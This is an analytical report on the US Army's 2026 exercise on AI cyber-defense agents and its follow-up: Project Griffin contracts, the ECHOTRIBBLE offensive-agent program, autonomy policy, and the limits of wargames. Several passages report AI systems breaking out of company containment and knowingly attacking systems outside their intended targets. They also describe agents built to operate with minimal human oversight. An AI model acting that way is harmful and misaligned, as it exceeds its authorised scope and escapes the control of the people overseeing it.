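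Sok concluded from the Hugging Face case, which he called a "reality check", that the Army should hurry to get ahead of adversaries. That is a sound response to the threat from adversaries. But the same incidents also suggest that defenders' own agents may be hard to contain, because the companies involved failed to contain their models despite knowing them better than any customer does.

The Army's position is safer in one respect because its own agents have narrow roles and do not use commercial frontier models, so they are probably less capable of breaking out of containment. That protection will shrink if the Army turns to stronger models to keep up with stronger attackers.

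### Which rules apply?

The Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover cyber agents. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The exclusion dates from the first version in 2012, when Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) linked it to the department's wish to respond quickly to computer threats.

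For physical weapons, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they reach troops. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request instructions from its operator.

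Even these rules do not require a person to approve every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The directive also waives the senior review for some weapons that defend a staffed base against very sudden or very numerous attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. The department has for years accepted that a machine may shoot down incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot, and the Army's argument for cyber defense is similar.

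IRON would probably fall outside the directive even without the cyber exclusion, because an agent that locks a clerk's account is not really a weapon. The department's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply more widely. They make personnel responsible for the use of AI and require that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. IRON's kill switch would help meet the second requirement. But the principles are broad and do not specify which actions an agent may take without human approval.

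President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That period ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the update or whether a new version would keep the cyber exclusion. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the "compressed" schedule and asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the department would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies.

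Another policy ordered by the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) may matter more for the Army's networks. It is due within the same 90 days and is meant to govern AI in national security systems, the government's term for its military and intelligence computer systems. The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An agent that acts first and lets a person correct it afterwards could meet that definition. The White House therefore seems to have left room for human-on-the-loop defense, though the detailed policy could be stricter.

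Pugh said in August that autonomous agents in cyberspace raise "different levels of policy and legal questions". Lawrence reports that Pugh described Project Griffin as an attempt to have agents respond alongside a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

### ECHOTRIBBLE, a separate program for attack

Army Cyber Command is also developing AI agents to carry out attacks, under the codename ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes the program using documents that The Intercept obtained. No published account connects the program with the April exercise, which was defensive.

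According to the documents, the agents would move through an adversary's systems on their own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". Answers for potential contractors state that the program is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and that neutralizing a target can mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, the software would spread from device to device, report back to the Army as little as possible and remove itself when finished.

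Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a public event page saying that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to other networks. An agent in such a system may have no way to ask for approval. People would have to decide beforehand where and what it should attack, by setting what the documents call "predefined triggers", and could not easily change those decisions afterwards. An agent on the Army's own network can at least contact the staff who supervise it.

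David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous", given how current AI is known to fail. He said AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. Krueger founded Evitable, an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would probably oppose the program in any form, but the companies' own disclosures support his claim about these attacks.

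Two other experts raised more specific concerns, according to Bot Mutiny. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, worried about what an agent might damage on the way to its target. If an adversary has hidden its control system inside an American water utility, an agent that attacks the system might also shut down the utility. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, said that current public models lack the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise an action as a bad idea.

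Army Cyber Command did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. Eubank had said a week earlier that all work was human-in-the-loop, but he was describing agents already in use, which did not include ECHOTRIBBLE because it was not yet a working system.

Directive 3000.09 would not require senior officials to review ECHOTRIBBLE, although ECHOTRIBBLE resembles a weapon far more than IRON does. The law of war still applies to cyber attacks in an armed conflict, and a commander would need authority to launch one. Those rules govern whether to attack and whom, but not how much an agent may decide while carrying out the attack.

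Stanciuc reports that the Army and a partner organisation, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, received 65 proposals and chose one on 8 October, but does not name the company. According to slides from a June event, the prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. By October that date was probably unrealistic, because the company did not yet have a contract. If the six months ran from the day the bid was chosen, the prototype would be due in April 2027.

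## What did the Army do after the exercise?

Project ARDS, the Army's main follow-up to the April exercise, produced its first contracts in October 2026. In April, officials had talked of pilots within 30 to 90 days and of tests in two units. By early December, there was still no public report of a unit using any of the purchased tools. In August, Army Cyber Command was already searching the network every day with agents it had built itself, but it attributes those agents to a source other than the exercise.

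### From about 20 ideas to three projects

The April exercise led to ARDS, AFCEA reports. Pugh modelled ARDS on Project ARIA, which had grown out of the September 2025 exercise. "We replicated that specifically for cyber," AFCEA quotes him as saying in August. In a call for proposals reproduced by Intelligence Community News, the Army's contracting office described Griffin as part of Pugh's ARDS "Tabletop Exercise (TTX) Program", as if the discussion and the purchases were one activity.

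Pugh's office began with about 20 possible capabilities and cut them to three projects. Eubank left the exercise with 19 notes, but that must have been a different list, since none of his notes was a product. The Army has not published either list, so it is hard to tell how many of the 20 ideas came from the companies and how many the Army already wanted.

The Army had been assessing Panoptic Junction, a monitoring tool, since 2024, so the exercise could have influenced only its later work on the tool. Al Mollenkopf, Eubank's science advisor, leads that work. According to AFCEA, Pugh was adding the purple teams. In August Pugh said that the three projects were "at varying stages", and Griffin appears to be the only one for which the Army has since announced contracts.

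### Project Griffin: a hundred bids, two winners

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April | The exercise | 0 |
| 19 August | Pugh announces that a call for proposals is coming | 114 |
| 21 August | The call is public by this date | 116 |
| 27 August | Proposals are due | 122 |
| 12 October | Pugh says the Army has narrowed the field to two | 168 |
| 28 October | The Army has named the winners by this date | 184 |

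Companies had about a week to respond. Pugh had said he did not want a call that stayed "open for months". A short deadline also favours companies that already have something to sell. The Army received more than 100 submissions and, according to Lawrence, narrowed them to ten companies and then to two. It had reserved the right to limit pitches to seven companies, so it either heard from more than seven or made another cut before the pitches.

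On 12 October, Pugh expected to announce the awards that Friday, but the announcement came in the last week of October. The winners were Amazon Web Services, which had sent an executive to the April exercise, and World Wide Technology, a large firm that installs and connects other companies' technology. World Wide Technology is not among the twelve participants officials named.

The two awards total $2.6 million, Harper reports. The Army has not said how it divided the money. If an engineer costs a company $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the awards would fund fewer than nine years of one engineer's work across both firms. That could pay for adapting existing products and trying them on a small part of the network, but it would cover little of the cost of defending all of the Army's networks. Keith Linenberger, a vice president at World Wide Technology, called his company's share a "prototype"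 and said the company was doing similar work for the Air Force.

The Army has not published how the work is divided, so it is also unclear whether the two companies are competing or building different parts of one system. In August, Sok said that Griffin would combine several solutions, which suggests that the companies are building different parts. Linenberger described connecting AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use, which would fit alongside a decision-making system from Amazon.

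The Army changed its term for AI between August and October, so readers searching for later news of Griffin may miss it. In August the Army asked for "Agentic Artificial Intelligence". In the October announcement, Pugh referred to "SI-enabled" tools and "agentic SI". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The Defense Department now has a Super Intelligence Office. According to the office's announcement, carried by Soldier Systems (2026), existing programs and solicitations would continue "under the new banner". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. The new wording does not mean that the Army bought such a system, or that Griffin changed between August and October.

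### The fast purchasing routes

Griffin used a commercial solutions opening, which the department's purchasing regulations define in *212.7000 Scope of subpart* as a "general solicitation" for innovative commercial products or services. The Army describes a problem and asks who has a product that could solve it, instead of writing detailed requirements first.

The office that bought Griffin had explained the method a year earlier, when it used the same process for electronic warfare equipment. According to *CPE-IEW&S Kicks Off First CSO Solicitation Focused on Electromagnetic Warfare* (Nesaw, 2025), the Army first posts its need online, and companies answer with a short paper. The Army then invites the companies with the most promising papers to present or demonstrate their products. The Army and the company draw up the scope, timetable and terms of the work together, but only after the company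 has been chosen. Kim Nugent, who heads contract planning at the office, summed up the question to industry as "what do you have already built that fits this need?"

The result is usually either a contract under the federal rules for buying commercial products or an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most of the ordinary purchasing rules. The Army has not said which it used for Griffin. Settling the scope last saves time, but it means nobody can tell from the public call exactly what the Army will get for its $2.6 million.

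The Army issued Griffin as a "Call for Solutions" through its Army Open Solicitation, a standing framework that it launched in May 2025 so that offices would not have to start each purchase from nothing. According to Lynch (2025) in *Army Open Solicitation*, a company can submit an idea at any time under one of the Army's broad mission areas, or an Army office can publish a Call for Solutions with its own requirements and deadline.

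The framework allows very quick awards. One contracting office went from a request for proposals to a contract in 16 days, and another program considered 27 vendors and made its first award within a month. Griffin took nearly ten weeks from call to announcement, with roughly four times as many bidders as the second program. The longer time seems reasonable for a tool that could disconnect parts of the Army's own network.

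In its account of the exercise, the Army had also named FUZE as a way to pay for pilots. FUZE comprises four older funding programs, which the Army put under one management in September 2025 with a projected budget of $750 million a year. Aumendo (2026) explains in *FUZE* that the programs cover different stages of a product's life. A company might win a prize in an xTech competition for a first idea and then get a small-business research grant to develop it. A third program pays for testing the prototype under realistic conditions, and a fourth helps the company manufacture it in quantity. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has called this a "cradle-to-grave capital funding model", according to DefenseScoop (2025).

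FUZE borrows from venture capital, whose investors back many young companies and expect some to fail. FUZE aims to take 70 days or less to turn a concept into a prototype that units can use. The U.S. Army reports in *Army's 'Pathway for Innovation' fast-tracks testing and scaling of new capabilities* that the winners of one xTech competition got their systems to soldiers in Hawaii within 21 days.

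There is no public evidence that FUZE money paid for Griffin. Much of FUZE is for start-ups and small businesses, and neither of Griffin's winners is a start-up or small business, although the program's testing fund could in principle have contributed. The $2.6 million would be about a third of one percent of a year's FUZE budget, so a shortage of money probably did not delay Griffin.

Aumendo, an Army acquisition officer, also warns that this "fail fast" approach to buying can produce what he calls an "80% solution", which works by itself but does not fit the Army's other systems and leaves a patchwork that is expensive to maintain. This matters particularly for cyber defense because the Army's networks are already a patchwork, and several quickly purchased agents could add to it.

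### Did the Army keep its April timetable?

Officials never publicly said when the 30 to 90 days would start. The U.S. Army's account suggests that the period was a deadline for starting pilots, while Axios's report suggests that it was the length of each trial. Whether the Army met the timeline depends on which one officials meant.

| What "30 to 90 days" might mean | Latest date | Position in early December 2026 |
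|---|---|---|
| Pilots start within 90 days of the exercise | 26 July 2026 | Missed, as far as is publicly known |
| Pilots start within 90 days of the Army naming the companies | Late January 2027 | Still possible |
| Each trial in the lab lasts 30 to 90 days | None | No trial reported |

Most people reading the Army's account in May would have assumed the timeline started with the exercise. Pugh encouraged that assumption when he told reporters, "We need these capabilities now." By 26 July the Army had not yet asked companies for proposals. In August Pugh sounded less certain that there would be a pilot, saying of the call for proposals, "We may or may not come out with a pilot."

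The schedule probably slipped. The command could have quietly run some lab trials between May and August, since they were supposed to come before formal procurement, and used the results to choose the three projects. That would explain some of the delay. But none of the officials who spoke about ARDS in August or October mentioned any trials, and they would have had good reason to mention successful ones.

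The Army took about 115 days, most of the six months, to go from the exercise to a public call to industry, and then less than 70 days to name two companies. The fast purchasing route was roughly as fast as promised. Deciding what to buy took longer, which is the kind of delay Eubank meant when he distinguished organizational speed from machine speed. ARIA's teams had needed about four months after their exercise to get approved plans, so the second exercise did not make this stage noticeably quicker.

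Breaking Defense reported a promise of tests in two units, but that promise is harder to check. In October Eubank named only one organisation, Army Cyber Command's Task Force Secure, which will run Griffin under a lieutenant colonel. The Army has not said whether the $2.6 million came from the money it had set aside for quick purchases.

If Griffin had matched the xTech winners' 21 days, a tool would have reached Task Force Secure by about 18 November. One may have arrived without an announcement. But the Army would be right to take longer, because connecting an agent that can isolate computers to a live military network is much more complicated than giving equipment to a division in Hawaii.

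The Army also drifted somewhat from Pugh's insistence in April that it would take existing tools rather than write new requirements. Its call for Griffin was specific, down to the kill switch and the "undo" function. These requirements are sensible, but it is unlikely that any company already had a product that met all of them on an army's network, so the winners probably have a good deal left to build. Six months from a discussion to two contracts is still quick for military purchasing, but the Army had promised something quicker, for a scenario set in 2027.

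### Task Force Lexington

The Army's fastest progress with defensive agents in 2026 came from Task Force Lexington. Eubank revealed in August that Army Cyber Command had set up the group in April to create and train AI agents. It had eight to ten civilians and service members, led by a lieutenant colonel about to become a colonel, according to DefenseScoop. Within about 45 days, they had agents that imitated how people in the command work. Eubank said the group was "way ahead" of where he had expected it to be.

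The task force gives each agent a job that people hold in the cyber force. The first agents included developers, who write software; data engineers, who make records usable; host analysts, who examine individual computers for signs of an intruder; and exploitation analysts, who study how an attacker could get into a system. The task force also takes requests from the rest of the command, including routine ones such as help with writing situation reports.

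In the human force, a mission element is a small group within a cyber protection team, which hunts for intruders and helps remove them. The command's 17 "agentic mission elements" may therefore be groups of agents rather than single agents. DefenseScoop's report of Eubank's remarks could be read as including the command's cyber protection elements in the 17, but AFCEA's report lists them separately.

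In October, Lawrence reports, Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, adding network analysts and analytic support to the earlier roles. The task force was also sharing its tools with other military cyber organisations, including the department's cyber defense command. The program had therefore gone well beyond a demonstration, but the Army has published no figures on how many intruders the agents have found or how often they raise false alarms.

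Eubank, who took part in the exercise and commands the task force, attributes the task force to a trip that members of his command had made to the West Coast to talk to what he called "a bunch of really smart folks". In an earlier speech he mentioned a visit to the Pentagon's innovation hub in California. They came back convinced that the best way to bring AI into the command was to give the job to a small group that did nothing else. The timing supports his account, since the task force also dates from April and the exercise took place on the 27th. If the exercise had prompted the task force, the command would have had to set it up within three days.

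The discussion may still have influenced how the task force operates, because Eubank's daily meetings on the agents' limits address the question of risk he took from it. But the agents don't fulfill the April promises, which concerned tools from industry.

Eubank's task force does not use commercial frontier models, the most capable ones from companies like OpenAI and Google, although both companies had sent executives to the Pentagon. Eubank wanted to save on tokens and to show that the command could do the work without the largest companies, though it still has some support from industry. He also cited a lack of AI governance and warned that without governance "we're going to price ourselves out of business". His warning suggests that he was thinking at least partly of rules on who may use a model and how much they may spend, not only of rules on safety.

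There are practical reasons for this position, though it is an odd one for a command that had spent half a day asking such companies for help. A customer that can build an adequate agent on a cheaper model can negotiate better terms with the suppliers of expensive ones, and it does not depend on a supplier that may raise its prices or refuse certain requests. A small model may also be good enough for narrow tasks such as sorting log files.

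It is also not a policy for the whole Army. By late October the Army planned to connect frontier models to Project Gatekeeper, its program for checking suppliers' software, according to a DefenseScoop headline. Army Cyber Command will soon use both approaches, with Task Force Lexington building agents on cheaper models while Task Force Secure runs what Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology deliver. Amazon sells access to its own models and to those of several other companies, and the Army has not said which, if any, Griffin will use.

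## How far can the exercise's conclusions be trusted?

Journalists and officials have called the April exercise a wargame, which makes its conclusions sound better tested than they were. Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), a standard work, defines a wargame as a model of warfare, without real forces, in which opposing players make decisions that change what happens next. As far as the published accounts show, nobody at the Pentagon played the adversary. SCSP decided beforehand what the attacks would be like, and nothing an executive suggested could change whether they succeeded.

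### Seminars, games and live tests

| Format | What the attacker does | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Follows the organisers' script | The April exercise | Ideas, gaps in policy, who is responsible for what |
| Game with opposing sides | Chooses moves, and an umpire or a rule decides the results | Lawmakers against an AI agent, July 2026 | How plans hold up when somebody tries to beat them |
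| Live exercise or test | Attacks working computers, usually on a closed network | US Cyber Command's Cyber Flag | Whether tools and teams stop particular attacks |

Suppose an executive proposes an agent that isolates any infected machine within a second. In a seminar, officers can ask who would authorize this and which systems the agent must never touch. In a game, the opposing player might make healthy machines look infected, and an umpire would have to guess how many of them the agent disconnected. To measure that number, the Army would have to run the agent on a network while someone attacked it.

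Games have two further advantages over seminars. In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Perla and Ed McGrady argue that players learn partly because they have to live with the consequences of their own decisions. An executive who made a bad suggestion in April lost nothing by it. An opponent in a game can also do something the organisers never thought of. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run crisis games for the US government during the Cold War, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

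Whoever controls the rules of a war game can control its result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the side playing the enemy and sank much of the American fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The controllers then restored the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do, and the American side won.

Live exercises take much more time and many more people. Cyber Flag lasted nearly three weeks in July 2026 and involved more than 600 people from over 20 nations, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM conducts annual Cyber Flag exercise* (2026). A live test also has to be repeated before its results mean much. The AI defenders in the *Synthetic APTs* experiment stopped ten attacks out of ten on the simulated military network, but their true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at a 95% confidence level.

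Perla recommends combining games, analysis and exercises with real forces, because each can correct the mistakes of the others. A cheap seminar is a sensible way to begin, and the Army planned to test tools afterwards. Until it publishes results from those tests, the April discussion supports trying agents on the Army's networks but doesn't show that they work there.

### What the organisers decided in advance

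Pugh told Breaking Defense that "the premise" of the exercise was an adversary whose attacks arguably came faster than people could handle. The U.S. Army said the event's purpose was "to accelerate adoption of agentic AI for cyber defense". The organisers had therefore chosen both the problem and the general type of solution before the executives arrived. If the fourteen executives then spent half a day discussing how to use agents against such attacks, that is not evidence that attacks are too fast for people or that agents are the best response.

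An exercise can reasonably start from an assumption like this, just as a fire drill starts from the assumption of a fire. A drill can show that half the staff don't know where the exits are, but not how likely a fire is. The evidence on attack speed has to come from elsewhere, such as the AI Security Institute's tests and the campaigns of autumn 2026.

The organisers could have learned more by splitting the executives into two groups of seven. One group would have discussed the scenario as written, and the other a slower attack that a well-staffed team could handle. If both groups had recommended the same agents, the recommendation would not have depended on the speed of the attack, and the Army would have had reason to look for another explanation.

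A seminar's conclusions are most reliable when they rest on what participants know first-hand. Eubank's staff know how many offices must approve disconnecting a server, so his conclusion that organisational speed is a problem deserves considerable trust. The executives know what their products do for other customers, but not how they would behave on the Army's mix of old and new equipment. Nobody in the room could know how an enemy's agents will adapt in 2027.

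Opinions about how much freedom AI agents should have depend on how much risk a person will accept. Technology companies can describe that risk, but the Army has to decide whether to take it.

### The missing details

Exercise organisers often write an after-action report, which records what participants said, what problems they found and who should fix them. None of the three main accounts of the April exercise mentions one. The accounts describe a few of Eubank's 19 notes in general terms and quote very little of what the executives said.

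Other organisers have published more about their exercises. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* is an after-action report on a tabletop exercise in which officials and companies discussed how to handle a capable state's attack on critical infrastructure. It links its recommendations to findings from the discussion, so readers can disagree with a particular step in its reasoning, which is hard to do with the April exercise.

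The Army has good reason to keep some details secret, since a description of its weakest networks would help an attacker. The US cybersecurity agency CISA likewise did not disclose the incident it simulated with AI companies in June 2024, and Axios calls such secrecy standard practice for tabletop exercises. But the Army could report what the executives disagreed about without describing its networks. The accounts of the April exercise describe no disagreements, though 14 executives, many from competing companies, probably had some. It would be particularly useful to know whether anyone argued for giving agents less freedom, or for spending the money on replacing old equipment instead.

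### CISA's exercise of June 2024

Of the comparable events, CISA's exercise was the closest in format to the Army's. Axios reports that more than 50 AI experts from the US government, other governments and companies spent four hours on it. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palo Alto Networks took part, and all four were at the Pentagon two years later.

CISA wanted to know how the government and companies should share information when somebody attacks an AI system. Clayton Romans, an associate director at the agency, said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. This result is modest but trustworthy, because companies such as OpenAI can tell CISA directly whom to contact during an incident.

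The discussion also contributed to written guidance. CISA held a second exercise in San Francisco that September and published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook explains what information companies can voluntarily share about an attack on an AI system and what CISA will do with it. Neither exercise could show that companies would follow the playbook during a real attack, when their lawyers might advise them to say as little as possible.

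### The CSIS game of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, the policy institute CSIS ran a game with an active opponent. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group from two House committees played the US government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China's. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China effectively quarantines Taiwan and prepares cyberattacks on the US transport networks that would carry troops and supplies.

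Each side distributed a limited number of tokens across ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

In the first move, the players spread their tokens widely, and Red Kraken focused its attacks on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. In the second, the players protected the main transport hubs, so the agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the military. In the third, it attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the players had left undefended and tried to corrupt the data they used to make decisions. CSIS concluded that Beijing could slow an American mobilization without doing much permanent damage, and that an adaptive opponent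 had made the game more realistic.

The result is partly due to the rules, under which almost any attacker would beat a defender who spreads resources thinly. CSIS does not give the number of tokens, but suppose each side had 30. If Washington puts three on each of the ten targets, Beijing can win any one of them with six. If Washington spreads its tokens unevenly, at least one target has three or fewer, so six are still enough if Beijing can find it. To protect every target from an attacker who puts all 30 tokens on one, Washington would need 28 on each, or 280 in total.

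Real defense is less one-sided than the exercise, because some measures protect many targets at once. A second login step that fake websites cannot capture makes intrusions harder at ports, railways and software companies, but a token in the exercise protects only the target it sits on. CSIS itself recommends that federal contracts require such logins.

The players were politicians and their staff. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* lists five members of Congress among them, including Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. The players may have learned a lot about the choices involved, but a professional team might have defended better. The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so that people could speak candidly. The detailed account of the moves therefore comes from CSIS.

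### Does an AI opponent behave like a real one?

CSIS wrote that the game showed "how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing", but its article does not report that outside experts on China checked the agent's moves. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game designed mainly to make this kind of check. The National Security Institute at George Mason University ran it in November 2025 with 15 military representatives from NATO countries, mostly defense attachés. They faced an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT playing Russia in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic.

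The institute told the model how much weight to give to different Russian institutions and penalized moves that risked escalation. In each of five turns, which together represented about 24 hours, the model had to choose a single national response. When Norway tried to board the platform, for example, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged video footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés and outside experts on Russia then assessed how realistic the model had been.

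The experts found the model's moves coherent and often recognizably Russian. The attachés had to argue among themselves about how to respond, as they might have against a good human opponent. But the experts thought the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a wildly disproportionate step, and it sometimes seemed to apply pressure whatever NATO did. It also explained its choices too little for the players to interpret Russia's intentions.

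Wolfe traces much of this to the instructions, which rewarded caution and did not describe Vladimir Putin's personal style. A game with an AI opponent can therefore still contain its designers' assumptions, and players are less likely to notice them in the AI's instructions than in a written scenario. Red Kraken was a custom agent and probably better than the 2025 model. Its training on past Chinese operations should make it good at repeating them, but the April scenario was about an adversary that does something new.

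An AI opponent would still have improved the Army's exercise. If an agent had responded to each executive's proposal with the easiest way around it, the officers could have seen which proposals worked even after an attacker adapted.

### Do the lessons agree?

In October 2026 another simulation pointed to weaknesses in American cyber defenses against China. Its organisers concluded that Washington needs to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taiwan's government without starting an open war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*).

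The CSIS game also suggests that civilian systems matter, and the Army largely left them out of its exercise when it asked how to protect its own networks. In the game, Beijing delayed American forces by attacking ports and private logistics companies, so an Army with perfectly defended networks might still have had trouble reaching the Pacific. The comparison is limited, though, because the Army's networks were not among the game's ten targets, and Red Kraken could not have attacked them even if that had been the better move.

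The exercises also covered different levels of conflict. In the Army's scenario, a cyber war against military networks had already begun. The organisers of the October exercise were worried about pressure that stays below open war, and CSIS described a crisis in which American officials cannot tell whether Beijing is signalling, preparing for war or already attacking. An adversary that stops short of war would stay at the peacetime end of the Army's risk continuum.

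CISA and CSIS both emphasized that officials and companies need to share information, and the Army's officials also wanted closer collaboration with industry. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who organize exercises with companies probably already believe in working with them.

The Army and CSIS exercises also both assumed a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027. Defense One reports that US spy agencies assessed earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. A scenario can be worth discussing even if it is unlikely, but the fact that both exercises used this one is not evidence that it was the right choice.

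Organisers can also overestimate their own side. Domino Theory's *War Game Tests Taiwan's Resilience* describes a tabletop exercise on how Taiwanese society would cope with a crisis. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator now at the Hudson Institute, praised the exercise's attention to civilians but found it too optimistic, because Taiwan's reserves were understaffed and a major defense bill was stuck in the legislature. The executives' proposals to the Army may also be too optimistic if they assumed accurate network records and enough trained people to supervise the agents.

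### Advice from companies that sell the product

The Army brought in the companies to advise it on where to invest in automated cyber defenses, according to Axios. Most of the twelve named participants sell AI models, security software or the cloud services that both run on. Amazon Web Services later won part of Project Griffin.

The Army should learn little from hearing a company praise its own product, even if the company is entirely honest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool has an even chance of being suitable for the Army. Its maker recommends it 95% of the time if it is suitable and 90% of the time if it is not, perhaps out of sincere optimism. A recommendation then raises the chance that the tool is suitable only from 50% to about 51%. Approval from an independent tester who approves 90% of suitable tools and 20% of unsuitable ones would raise it to about 82%.

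A company gains little by admitting that its own staff find agents hard to manage, so such an admission is worth taking seriously. If Eubank understood the executives correctly, many of them admitted to the same struggles as the Army, and this may be the most credible thing they told the Army.

The choice of participants probably affected the range of ideas more than the quality of any one idea. Companies that sell agents are likely to discuss which agents to buy, and they have less reason to point out that the Army might gain more from dividing its networks into sections or retiring old servers. SCSP's second problem, about legacy systems and uneven modernization, gave the executives a chance to raise such options, but it is unclear how many did.

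The officials also had an interest in the exercise looking useful, because Pugh's office and Army Cyber Command both stood to gain attention and money if it did. Nearly everything known about the day comes from these officials. That is normal for a government event, but it is another reason to prefer test results to descriptions of the discussion.

### The rules on conflicts of interest

Two sets of federal rules might seem to apply to an event like this. The first, on organisational conflicts of interest, is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases. It is meant to stop a company from writing requirements that favour its own product, competing with the help of information its rivals cannot get, or judging its own work for the government.

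Under the regulation's long-standing text, a company that writes the specifications for a purchase generally cannot then supply the product. This does not apply to companies that help officials refine specifications as industry representatives under government supervision. Companies may also give the government data about their own products when it asks. A discussion of existing products, hosted and attended by Army officials, looks much more like these exceptions than like a company writing specifications for its own contract. The main accounts do not mention any participant helping to write the Griffin call.

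The regulation also encourages officials to talk to industry before buying, as long as they don't give useful information to only some bidders. The participants heard about the Army's problems before most of their competitors, but the Army published the scenario and both problems a week later, more than three months before it asked for proposals. It would matter more if officials had told the executives something specific about Griffin that other bidders never learned, but none of the main accounts suggests that they did.

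The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, so the current wording may differ. The regulation would not apply directly if the Army used an "other transaction agreement" for Griffin, although the Army could still include its own conflict-of-interest terms in the agreement.

The second set of rules comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. When an agency sets up or uses a committee of outsiders to obtain advice, the act generally requires a written charter, balanced membership, minutes and public notice of meetings. Meetings are normally open to the public, though an agency can close one to protect classified information. Congress wanted the public to know who was advising the government, and wanted to keep any one interest from dominating the advice.

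The act probably did not cover the April exercise. The regulations that implement it exclude meetings where officials ask attendees for individual advice rather than a group recommendation, and the executives in April each made their own suggestions. The act would have been more likely to apply if the Army had asked them to agree on a list of investments, or had called the same 14 back every few months.

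None of the main accounts claims that the Army or a company broke either set of rules. But compliance alone doesn't establish how much to trust the advice. The exclusion for individual advice lets officials quickly consult whomever they like, but it also means nobody had to balance the membership or publish minutes.

### How good are the Army's replies?

The Army had good reason to invite suppliers, because they know what tools exist. Pugh wanted tools that the Army could use soon, and an academic critic of AI agents could not have told him what CrowdStrike was about to release. This doesn't justify inviting only suppliers, but the Army didn't quite do that, since officers from US Cyber Command and researchers from the Army Cyber Institute were there to question them.

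The Army can also point out that it chose Griffin's suppliers in an open competition with more than 100 submissions, rather than simply giving the contracts to companies it had invited to the exercise. One of the two winners, World Wide Technology, is not known to have attended.

Amazon's success is weak evidence that attending helped. If 100 companies had bid, including all 14 participants, and the Army had picked two winners at random, at least one participant would have won about 26% of the time. Amazon is also one of the largest suppliers of cloud computing to the government, so it would have been a strong candidate even without attending.

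An open competition is a good safeguard against the Army favouring a particular company, but a much weaker one against companies influencing what the Army decides to buy. More than 100 bidders competed to supply an agent that responds to attacks, and none could win by showing that the money would be better spent on something else.

Eubank's 19 notes are the best evidence against this second worry. They cover policy, staff and structure, and name no products. If the executives had turned the day into a sales pitch, the general in charge of the Army's cyber forces would probably have written down at least one. The notes are only one person's, and the Army did go on to buy tools, but they suggest that the executives did more than advertise.

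### Who funds SCSP?

SCSP had more influence over the discussion than any single company, because it designed and moderated the exercise. Breaking Defense calls SCSP independent, and it is neither a government body nor a supplier of security software. According to SCSP, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021 and chairs it.

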